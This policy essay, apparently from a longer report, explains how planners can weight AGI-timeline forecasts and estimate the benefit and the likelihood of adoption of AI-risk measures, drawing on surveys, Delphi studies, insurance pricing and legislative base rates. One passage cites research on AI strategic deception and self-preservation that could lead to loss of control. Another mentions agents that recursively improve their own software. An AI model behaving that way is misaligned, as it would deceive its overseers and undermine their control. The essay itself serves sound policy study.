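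Hidden weights do little harm in a stress test, where one bad scenario is enough to expose a weakness, but they matter when planners count scenarios to decide which measures to fund. Without weights, planners also have trouble knowing how much precaution is enough. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the common argument that governments should plan for the early arrival of AGI because too little preparation would do more harm than too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The harms of too much precaution, such as the loss of research prevented by a badly designed rule, are diffuse and easy to overlook.

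### What current forecasts offer

Planners who decide to weight scenarios can draw on many forecasts, but these disagree by decades. Sarma and colleagues review expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 2070. By early 2026 they expected it in about 2033, although the platform's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others.

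The reviewers rate specific dates for AGI as low in robustness, because AGI has not arrived and nobody has a track record of predicting it. They rate the general movement towards earlier dates as high, because it appears in surveys, markets and models. They therefore advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than build a plan around a single date.

Forecasts from later in 2026 are even further apart. In the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and skilled forecasters in April and May, and their median date for AGI was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction properly.

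On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August even the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group changed its view mainly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. On 19 November the trade publication Defense One ran an article by Croxton (2026), *‘I was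 seriously wrong’*, on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus, from Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | The platform's own criteria for AGI | About 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, from Lee | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |
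| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress |

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different milestones. AI could take over AI research years before it could do 90% of all office work at a competitive price. The different milestones don't explain all of the disagreement, though, and recent progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they had expected within six months tended to take between six and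 18 months. This is one writer's scoring over a short period, but it is a reason to shift some weight from the slower scenarios to the faster ones. The appliedAI Institute last reviewed its weights in August, before most of this evidence appeared.

Each measure also needs a forecast of the event it responds to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when people use it widely and when it changes the economy. A plan for containing a dangerous model depends on when the capability first exists, while a fund for redundant workers depends on when it changes the economy. After factories in the United States began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across whole sectors. AI is spreading much faster, but a planner who expects mass unemployment as soon as a laboratory breakthrough occurs may still be wrong by years.

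Ratings of evidence can't stand in for probabilities either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of AI behaviour such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The paper uses this phrase to mean that there is evidence for the danger but most of it comes from artificial experiments that may not carry over to real use, not that the chance is perhaps 10 or 20%. The evidence also concerns systems released up to mid-2025, so it lags well behind the models of late 2026.

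### Planning for the whole range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues that planners should not settle on a single date for transformative AI. Informed people have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world, and Ord thinks no one can reasonably be confident that their own camp is right. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

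Even people known for predicting a particular date consider a wide range of dates possible. Ord breaks down an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to later dates.

A planner who uses only the median of this distribution, 2030, can misjudge whether a measure will be ready in time. A measure that will be ready in January 2029, when the current term ends, is in time if AGI arrives in 2030. But there is a 28% chance that AGI comes before the measure is ready, so its chance of being in time is only 72%. The same planner would reject a second measure that will not be ready until January 2033, yet it has a 37% chance of being in time (0.13 + 0.24). That may be enough to justify the measure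 if it is cheap or would do a great deal of good.

Kokotajlo co-wrote the November update and would presumably now give the current term a much higher probability. If that probability were 60%, the first measure would be in time in only 40% of cases, which would be a strong reason to finish a basic version sooner.

Ord's essay describes two ways governments misuse uncertainty. Some ministers hear that experts disagree and assume whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen until it is too late to do much. Ord wants governments to hedge more against an early arrival, but also thinks that people who work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A late arrival would also come in a different world,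 perhaps with other leading companies and another main source of chips, so a measure written around today's firms might no longer fit.

### When the weights change the decision

Planners can often avoid the argument about weights by calculating the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and, after allowing for the chance that it fails, produces 40 units of benefit in a take-off and nothing otherwise. It breaks even if the probability of a take-off is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Weighting the British scenarios equally gives 0.2, which is too low to justify the measure. The appliedAI Institute gives its fastest scenario 0.45, which is high enough. Because the two estimates lead to different decisions, it may be worth paying for better forecasts.

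If the same measure produced 200 units of benefit, it would break even at 0.05. Both groups would then support it without having to agree on the exact probability. A table listing the break-even probability of every measure would show a government which of its disputes about the future of AI affect its decisions.

Weights are still needed when money is short. Suppose the measure with 200 units of benefit in a take-off competes with another of the same cost that produces 60 units in every scenario. Both are worth doing, but the budget covers only one. The first is the better choice if the probability of a take-off is above 60 ÷ 200, or 0.3. Officials would still have to decide whether the probability is above 0.3, but that is easier than agreeing on a precise figure.

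## Estimating how much good a measure would do

The break-even calculations used assumed benefits of 40 or 200 units in a take-off. To estimate a measure's actual benefit, a planner has to estimate its impact and its probability of effect. Both estimates require a comparison with what would happen if the responsible body did nothing.

### The comparison with not acting

The world usually changes even if a government does nothing, so a planner should compare a measure with what would happen without it. Suppose a government is considering a law that would make AI companies report serious incidents, and three of the five largest companies would soon start sharing such reports anyway. The law would change only the other two companies' behaviour, so the planner should credit it only with preventing the harm that their reports would prevent. For a British measure, the planner can use the Government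 Office for Science scenarios as the versions without the measure, then write a second version of each with the measure added.

Ranking measures by the size of the danger, as the appliedAI Institute does, can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 units to cyberattacks by AI agents and 100 to fraud with cloned voices. A measure that prevents 2% of the cyberattack losses saves 20 units, while one that prevents half of the fraud losses saves 50, so the measure against the smaller danger does more good.

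Some measures simply work or fail, and then impact and the probability of effect are easy to keep apart. Where a measure might work partly, it is easier to list the possible results. Say the reporting law has a 0.3 chance of preventing 40 units of harm and a 0.5 chance of preventing 10. It also has a 0.2 chance of adding 5 units of harm, because companies stop investigating incidents that they would have to report. Its expected benefit, if the government needs and adopts it, is:

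0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 16

This figure already includes the probability of effect, so the planner multiplies it only by the probabilities of need and adoption. The calculation can also include a harmful result, which the institute's impact scale cannot.

### Danger before and after mitigation

Most published numbers about AI risk describe dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked how much the dangers would shrink if people tried to reduce them. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

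Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a world in which governments and companies take no further steps against AI risks, and once for a world in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks.

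| Risk | No further steps | Pragmatic efforts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 points |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 9 points |
| AI concentrating power and wealth in few hands | 18.0% | 11% | About 7 points |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 points |

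Competition is the smallest of these four dangers, but its reduction is as large as any in absolute terms and the largest in proportion. Concentration of power is a greater danger, but the experts thought it harder to reduce. One of them argued that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures can't easily change.

A planner can't attribute these reductions to any particular measure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic efforts" short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a high risk has more room to fall. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale for every risk. These drops are so similar that many experts may have applied much the same discount to every risk.

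The study is still useful as a check. Someone who expects one cheap law to cut the chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack by 15 percentage points may be right, but they should explain why they expect more from it than these experts expected from a whole package of sensible policies.

### What expert agreement measures

In an older survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 specific measures that developers of large AI models could take, and 76 replied. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

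Sharing reports of safety incidents and security threats got the most agreement, at 70 to 91% depending on the risk. Risk assessments before a model's release got 70 to 86%, and outside audits before release got 62 to 87%. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits when they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

These percentages count people rather than harm prevented, so ranking measures by them favours modest ones that nobody objects to. Suppose all the experts agree that measure A would cut a danger by 2%. Half of them think measure B would cut it by 40%, and the other half think B would do nothing. A gets 100% agreement and B gets 50%, but the average expected reduction is 2% for A and 20% for B.

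Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This was a reasonable way to study the measures themselves, but it excludes most of the reasons a measure might fail. In their comments, experts worried that auditors might lack independence, that no standard methods existed for evaluating models, and that regulators might receive more incident reports than they could use. A planner has to include these risks in the estimate. If an audit has a 0.8 chance of being effective under a good regulator and a 0.1 chance under a weak one, and the two are equally likely, its overall chance of being effective is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45.

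The survey is a better guide to which dangers a measure addresses. About 72% of the experts agreed that restricting the risky capabilities of released models, such as their ability to act autonomously or use other software, would reduce disruption of critical sectors, but only about 33% thought it would reduce harmful bias. A single impact score for each measure hides such differences, so the planner should record which danger the score refers to.

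Only 8% of those who replied worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited, so the people who would have to carry out the measures had little influence on the results. The survey is also two years old, and the experts were thinking of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Some measures may work less well on current systems, while others, such as outside testing of a model's autonomy, may now be more valuable.

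### Language models as raters

Surveys of this kind are slow and can't cover every combination of measures. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do the rating. It studied three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the possible actions. The 31 actions against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways.

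The method starts with a short story about a harm about five years in the future. A language model rewrites the story as if a chosen set of measures were in force. A model then rates how severe the harm is in each version and how many people it affects. The difference between the two versions counts as the benefit. A search program tries many sets, compares them by their benefit and by the cost and public support of each measure, then keeps the better sets and recombines them.

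When the search minimized only harm, it selected 11 measures on average, which lowered severity by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When harm, cost and public support counted equally, it usually selected a single measure, and severity still fell by 1.28 points, almost three-quarters as much. The extra measures may add little, but a language model rewriting a story to include a new policy may also tend to make the story happier, whatever the policy is. A planner could test for this by adding an irrelevant policy, such as longer public library hours, and measuring how much severity falls.

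Barnett and colleagues state that their data concern perceived rather than actual reductions in harm. They adjusted the rating model to match the judgements of ordinary people, and its severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of a test group. This is good evidence that the model can predict how serious a story will seem to readers, but it does not show whether a law would change what happens outside the story. The method's advantage is that each run costs only $60 to $180, which makes it suitable for finding promising combinations that experts can then examine.

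### Whose predictions to trust

It is unclear who would best predict the effects of measures. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' greater accuracy extends to technical fields like AI or to the distant future. Barnett and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than people did.

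Someone who is good at predicting when a capability will appear may still be poor at predicting what a law will change. To test raters' predictions about laws, planners could ask each of them, before an incident-reporting rule takes effect, how many reports companies will file in the first year and how many of those will lead a company to change a model. A year later, planners could score the answers and give more weight to the raters who did well. This would take time, but governments will be rating AI measures for many years.

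### A 23-point difference from 2023

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a bad outcome with and without a measure. Some of the clearest examples come from a workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in 2023. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers of about 20 participants, a mix of professional forecasters and subject experts. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Aldred warns against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

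One question concerned programs such as Auto-GPT, then new, which let a language model plan and carry out tasks by calling it repeatedly. Participants feared that such agents would start improving the software around them, and that each improvement would make the next one easier. The proposed measure would restrict APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a model, to stop language models from calling themselves in this way. Participants gave the restriction a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. They put the chance of the feared development at 90% without the restriction and 67% with it.

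The restriction therefore seems to be worth 23 percentage points if the government adopts it. At a 7% chance of adoption, the overall risk is:

0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.884

If a campaign raised the chance of adoption by ten points, to 17%, the risk would be:

0.17 × 0.67 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.861

The campaign would cut the risk by 2.3 percentage points, which is 10% of the 23-point difference between 90% and 67%. A funder could compare this reduction with the campaign's cost and with the results of other campaigns. But the calculation is correct only if the restriction *causes* the whole difference, and the participants were not asked whether it does. They estimated how likely the development was in futures where the government had adopted the restriction, and those futures may differ from the rest in many other ways.

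Another of the workshop's forecasts suggests one such difference. The participants gave a 5% chance that the United States would adopt both the API restriction and a ban on publishing the most powerful language models. With both in force, they put the risk at 60%. Taken literally, this means that in five of every seven futures with an API restriction, the ban is also in force. We can then work out the risk in the remaining two:

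(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) ÷ 0.02 = 0.845

By this calculation, the API restriction without the ban lowers the risk only from 90% to about 85%. Ten more points of adoption would lower the risk by about half a point instead of 2.3. Nobody at the workshop made this forecast, and the result is sensitive to rounding in the 5% and 7%. But it shows how the estimated effect of one measure can include the effect of another that governments tend to adopt at the same time.

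### When an accident comes first

An accident could create the same illusion. The workshop's participants thought that limits on the computing power used to train AI had a 30% chance of adoption by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. They defined a moderate catastrophe as one that led a senior official of a major power to publicly express concern. Such an event would also frighten companies, investors and users, who might become more careful even without a new law.

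The next table uses invented numbers for 10,000 possible futures in which the restriction has no effect. The feared development happens in 55% of the futures with an accident and 97% of those without one, regardless of the restriction.

| | Futures with the restriction | Development happens | Futures without the restriction | Development happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident first | 500 | 275 (55%) | 1,500 | 825 (55%) |
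| No accident | 200 | 194 (97%) | 7,800 | 7,566 (97%) |
| All | 700 | 469 (67%) | 9,300 | 8,391 (90%) |

The bottom row reproduces the workshop's 67% and 90%, even though the restriction itself does not reduce the risk. In most of the futures with a restriction, an accident happened first and made people careful. A campaign for the restriction would mostly add futures in which it passes without an accident, and the risk in those would stay at 97%.

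A simple comparison of futures with and without a law can also understate the law's benefit, because governments may be more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing fastest and the danger is greatest. The risk in those futures would have been unusually high without the law. The law might even look harmful, much as hospitals look dangerous if you compare the death rates of people inside and outside them.

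Planners can reduce the problem by rewording the question. They can ask forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the measure on a certain date for a reason that has nothing to do with AI, such as a bargain over an unrelated bill, and that everything before that date is the same with or without the measure. They can also ask for separate estimates with and without an accident. If forecasters think that the restriction would cut the risk by 10 points after an accident and by 4 points otherwise, and that an accident has a 0.2 chance, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2 points. These methods account only for differences somebody has thought of, so forecasters should also explain how they expect the measure to lower the risk.

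### Following a measure through a scenario

A planner can get such an explanation by tracing the measure through a scenario, writing down who acts and when, how each of the other parties responds, and what has to be true for the next step to happen. The planner then compares the outcome with that of the same scenario without the measure. AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many proposals run into difficulties as soon as someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better.

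Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* applies this test to American policy, using four broad scenarios. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the US government has no strong agreement with China, so it builds a lead of at least a year and uses that lead to make AI safe. In Plan C, companies race, but at least one leading company takes safety fairly seriously. In Plan D, the leading company doesn't. Marsh thinks Plan A would be by far the safest but is the least likely.

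Export controls on advanced chips show why the tracing is useful. In Plan B, if powerful AI arrives soon, controls deny China computing power and help the United States keep its lead. But they also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are hard to count. These uncounted chips make Plan A harder to carry out, since each side needs to know that the other is not training models in secret. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make them much less effective. Marsh is unsure whether the controls do more good than harm.

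Highly secure data centres raise a similar problem. They would make it much harder for a foreign state to steal a model, but they might also make it harder for outsiders to notice that a company was making dangerous progress. Marsh has doubts about three other popular proposals: controls on chip-making equipment, preparations to sabotage rival data centres, and a national "Manhattan Project" for AI.

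A register of AI chips does better. The United States could start one alone, using its intelligence agencies and existing legal powers, and compare it with a Chinese register later. In Plan A, the register helps each country check that the other is keeping the agreement. In the other three plans, it does little harm and keeps an agreement possible. Marsh also supports a congressional committee on AGI with the power to summon company leaders, and preparing equipment that would let data centres run approved models but not train new ones.

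After tracing the steps from a measure to its effect, the planner can estimate each one. Suppose a chip register raises the chance of an agreement from 5% to 7%, and an agreement lowers the chance of a disaster from 40% to 20%. The register then lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where people will disagree. Someone who thinks an agreement is impossible will put the register's effect on its chances at zero, and someone who thinks China would cheat will give a lower figure for how much an agreement reduces the risk. The same method works for measures that help in some scenarios and harm in others. If export controls prevent 30 units of harm in a scenario with a probability of 0.3 and cause 20 in one with a probability of 0.2, their expected benefit is 9 − 4, or 5 units.

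The weakness of tracing is that a well-written story can be more persuasive than it deserves. Every step the writer adds makes the story more vivid and less likely to happen exactly as described. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor, or stick too closely to their first estimate. Marsh's use of four plans helps with this. Having an opponent of the measure write some of the steps would help more, because supporters tend to imagine that other people will react conveniently.

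### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Tracing explains how a measure might help, but someone still has to estimate how much loss it would prevent. Insurers in the United States already estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

Congress set up the terrorism programme in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, to share extreme losses between insurers and the government. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual "data call", in which it describes an attack in detail and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to 168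 hours. An earlier modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

The Treasury asks for the size of the loss but not its probability. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier theoretical paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), proposes estimating both. One team would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, would estimate the catastrophe's likelihood and cost. An agency would publish the results, and the first team would write another story. The separation matters because writers who have spent weeks on a disaster may come to overestimate its likelihood.

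The simplest model in *Dark Speculation* treats catastrophes as events that arrive at random, each with a loss of random size. If the size doesn't depend on how often they happen, then:

Expected yearly loss = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

To value a measure, a planner can have underwriters price the same disaster with and without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a week-long failure of a major cloud provider has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Better defences would halve the chance, saving $0.5 billion a year. Backup capacity would restore service in two days and cut the loss to $20 billion, saving $0.6 billion a year. With both measures, the expected loss would be 0.01 × $20 billion, or $0.2 billion a year, so together they would save $0.8 billion rather than the $1.1 billion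 sum of their separate savings. If companies are going to improve their defences anyway, the backup capacity is worth only $0.3 billion a year. This kind of overlap will affect any list with several measures against the same danger.

*Dark Speculation* also recommends stories that identify points where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe. In one example, an attacker uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The AI developer might have blocked the request, a laboratory might have checked who was using its equipment, and the transit authority might have closed the system sooner. Each point suggests a measure, and underwriters could price the attack again with that measure in place.

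Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters might be global and might trigger one another, which makes them much harder to price than a bomb in one city. Insurers also know far more about damaged buildings than about the collapse of an election, so the method will undervalue measures that protect things nobody insures. Finally, a price for one scenario doesn't cover a whole class of dangers. The chance of an attack happening exactly as the Treasury describes is close to zero, so the planner has to estimate how many similar attacks the scenario represents.

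An insurer that answers a data call also doesn't have to sell cover at the price its answer implies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which might produce more serious estimates because their buyers would bear some of the losses if a disaster occurred. Each AI developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices. If better containment lowered a company's surcharge by $10 million a year, that would be a rough estimate of the precaution's value to the bondholders, though not to everyone else a disaster would harm. Trout (2024) proposed a public version, in which a government agency would estimate the cost of AI disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run.

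Setting any of these prices requires data on how often AI systems cause losses and how large the losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies a gap in this data and recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. The same records could help researchers measure the effects of laws after they come into force. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Researchers could compare incidents involving models just above and just below that threshold. The larger models may cause more incidents because people use them for harder tasks, so researchers would need to measure how much the difference changed after the obligations began. With few models near the threshold, the estimate would be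 rough, but it would be based on what companies did under the law rather than on what experts expected them to do.

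## Estimating whether a measure will be adopted

Estimates of impact usually assume adoption, but most proposals are never adopted. To estimate the chance of adoption, a planner defines the event, checks how often similar events have happened, adjusts for how this case differs, and gives a range.

### Deciding what counts as adoption

A law can pass without the provisions that made people want it. Texas enacted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, but the final version had lost many of its obligations on private companies, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A correct forecast that Texas would pass the bill would have misled a planner who relied on it.

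Laws can also change after they pass. Colorado's governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. Legislators later postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026) and then cut back its scope considerably (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). If a measure has to be in force to do any good, the question should be whether it will be in force on a given date.

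A usable question names the body, the provision that matters, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. An organisation that wants such audits to spread could ask, "Will at least one other US state enact, by 31 December 2027, a law requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year?" Neither a voluntary scheme nor a bill awaiting the governor's signature would count.

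### Base rates for AI laws

The next step is to find a base rate, the share of similar proposals that have succeeded. Several counts are available for state AI laws.

| Count | Year | Bills introduced | Bills enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, all AI-related bills | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState, all AI-related bills | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| FPF, bills that could affect private AI development or use | 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |

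The last row comes from *The State of State AI* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. Its 20 successes include bills that had passed both chambers but might not yet have been signed.

The share of AI bills enacted in 2026 can only be roughly estimated so far. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July. In 2025 the centre had counted 121 by the same date and 159 by the end of the year. If 2026 follows the same pattern, the total will be 109 × 159 ÷ 121, or about 143, which is a little under 10% of the bills introduced. The two groups may not define an AI bill in the same way, so this percentage is reliable to one significant figure at most.

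People use counts of state AI bills to make opposite points. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that the states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 136 of 1,136 bills had passed, according to an earlier count by MultiState.

AI laws vary widely in what they cover and require. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media use one label for laws on deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Of MultiState's 144 laws from 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, and 22 bound only public bodies. The other 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI, and most of those were narrow. A 12% base rate therefore mostly describes measures that are much easier to pass than a mandatory audit. Dividing the 28 by all 1,208 bills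 would understate the adoption rate for such duties, because most of the bills never proposed them.

A narrower class of comparable measures fits better but has fewer cases. In 2025 California and New York passed safety laws for frontier models. Brennen reports that a handful of states introduced similar bills in 2026 and that only Illinois was about to enact one. That suggests a rate of perhaps one in five, but one more success or failure would change it a lot. A forecaster can compute rates for both the broader and narrower classes and start somewhere between them.

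One-year rates also tend to be too low for a measure with a later deadline. As MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains, most states run two-year sessions, so a bill that doesn't pass in its first year may pass in its second. Sponsors also try again after a bill fails. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in 2024 and signed a less demanding one, SB 53, a year later. If a measure has a 12% chance each year, the chance that at least one of four independent yearly attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts usually face the same opponents and so are not independent.

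### The federal figures

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counts 25 AI-related US federal laws from 2016 to 2025, an average of 2.5 a year. That is more than any other G20 country passed, but US states passed 150 in 2025 alone. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) had already described federal progress as slow. Across all subjects, Congress enacts around 2% of the bills its members introduce. This rate understates an idea's chances of becoming law, because the text of a failed bill often reappears in a large spending or defence bill.

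Some federal proposals have hardly any precedents. Take preemption, a federal law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill on 1 July 2025, and a later attempt failed too. Nobody should conclude from two failures in two attempts that the chance is zero. A simple correction, known as Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

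(0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.25

One method puts the chance that preemption is adopted at about 2%, and another puts it at 25%. The first treats preemption as an ordinary bill, although the president's support makes it unusual. The second uses no information about Congress. A forecaster who settles on 10% has to justify that number with specific evidence about this case.

### Adjusting for sponsors, opposition and timing

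Among these particulars, sponsors are the easiest to check. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the sponsor, cosponsors, committee and status of federal AI bills. A feature should raise the estimate only to the extent that it is more common among bills that pass than among bills that fail. Brennen found that 32% of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties. If only 16% of the failed bills did, bipartisan sponsorship would double the odds of passage. A 12% chance, which is odds of 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136, would then become odds of 0.273, or a probability of 21%.

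The 16% is invented, and without a real figure for failed bills, forecasters can't tell from the 32% whether bipartisan sponsors help. Forecasters should also avoid doubling the odds again for every good sign. A bill with bipartisan sponsors is more likely to get a committee hearing, so doubling the odds for both would count some of the same evidence twice.

Opposition is harder to judge because loud opponents are not always effective. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, down from 39 a year earlier, but the number of laws had fallen only from 121 to 109. Brennen found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given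 no sign of carrying out either threat, and that the Illinois audit bill had passed almost unanimously. The pressure may have affected the subjects of state laws more than their number. The order exempted child safety, and 14 states passed laws on companion chatbots, up from two in 2025.

Industry objections seem to work partly in the same way. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents a technology trade association's case against broad definitions, wide liability and inconsistent state rules. Broad bills have done badly, while narrower ones on the same subjects have passed. Such opposition lowers the chance that the original text will be adopted and may raise the chance of a weaker version, which is another reason to define carefully what counts as adoption.

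Timing can outweigh every other factor. About three-quarters of the state AI laws of 2025 were in place by 1 July. Once a state's legislative session has closed, a bill has almost no chance of adoption for the rest of the year, however popular it is. A bill that passes both chambers is much more likely to become law, but the governor can still veto it, as happened with SB 1047 and with the moratorium on data centres that Maine's legislature passed in 2026.

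The audit question can now get a number. Suppose legislators in five states introduce suitable bills in 2027. Each has a 15% chance, between the general rate of about 12% and the one in five for frontier bills. There is also a 15% chance that Congress blocks such laws first. If the five outcomes are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one state succeeds is:

0.85 × (1 − 0.85⁵) = 0.47

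A pessimist might give each bill an 8% chance and preemption a 25% chance, for an overall estimate of 26%. An optimist who uses 25% and 5% gets 72%. The central estimate is 47%, with a range of 26% to 72%. That range is very wide, but readers can dispute the assumptions behind each end. It is probably still too narrow, because the number of bills is a guess.

### Asking a group of experts

One person's adjustments can be badly wrong, so planners often ask several people. If the group just meets and talks, the most senior or most confident member tends to determine the estimate. Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for fields such as conservation and biosecurity, to get the benefit of discussion without letting one member dominate.

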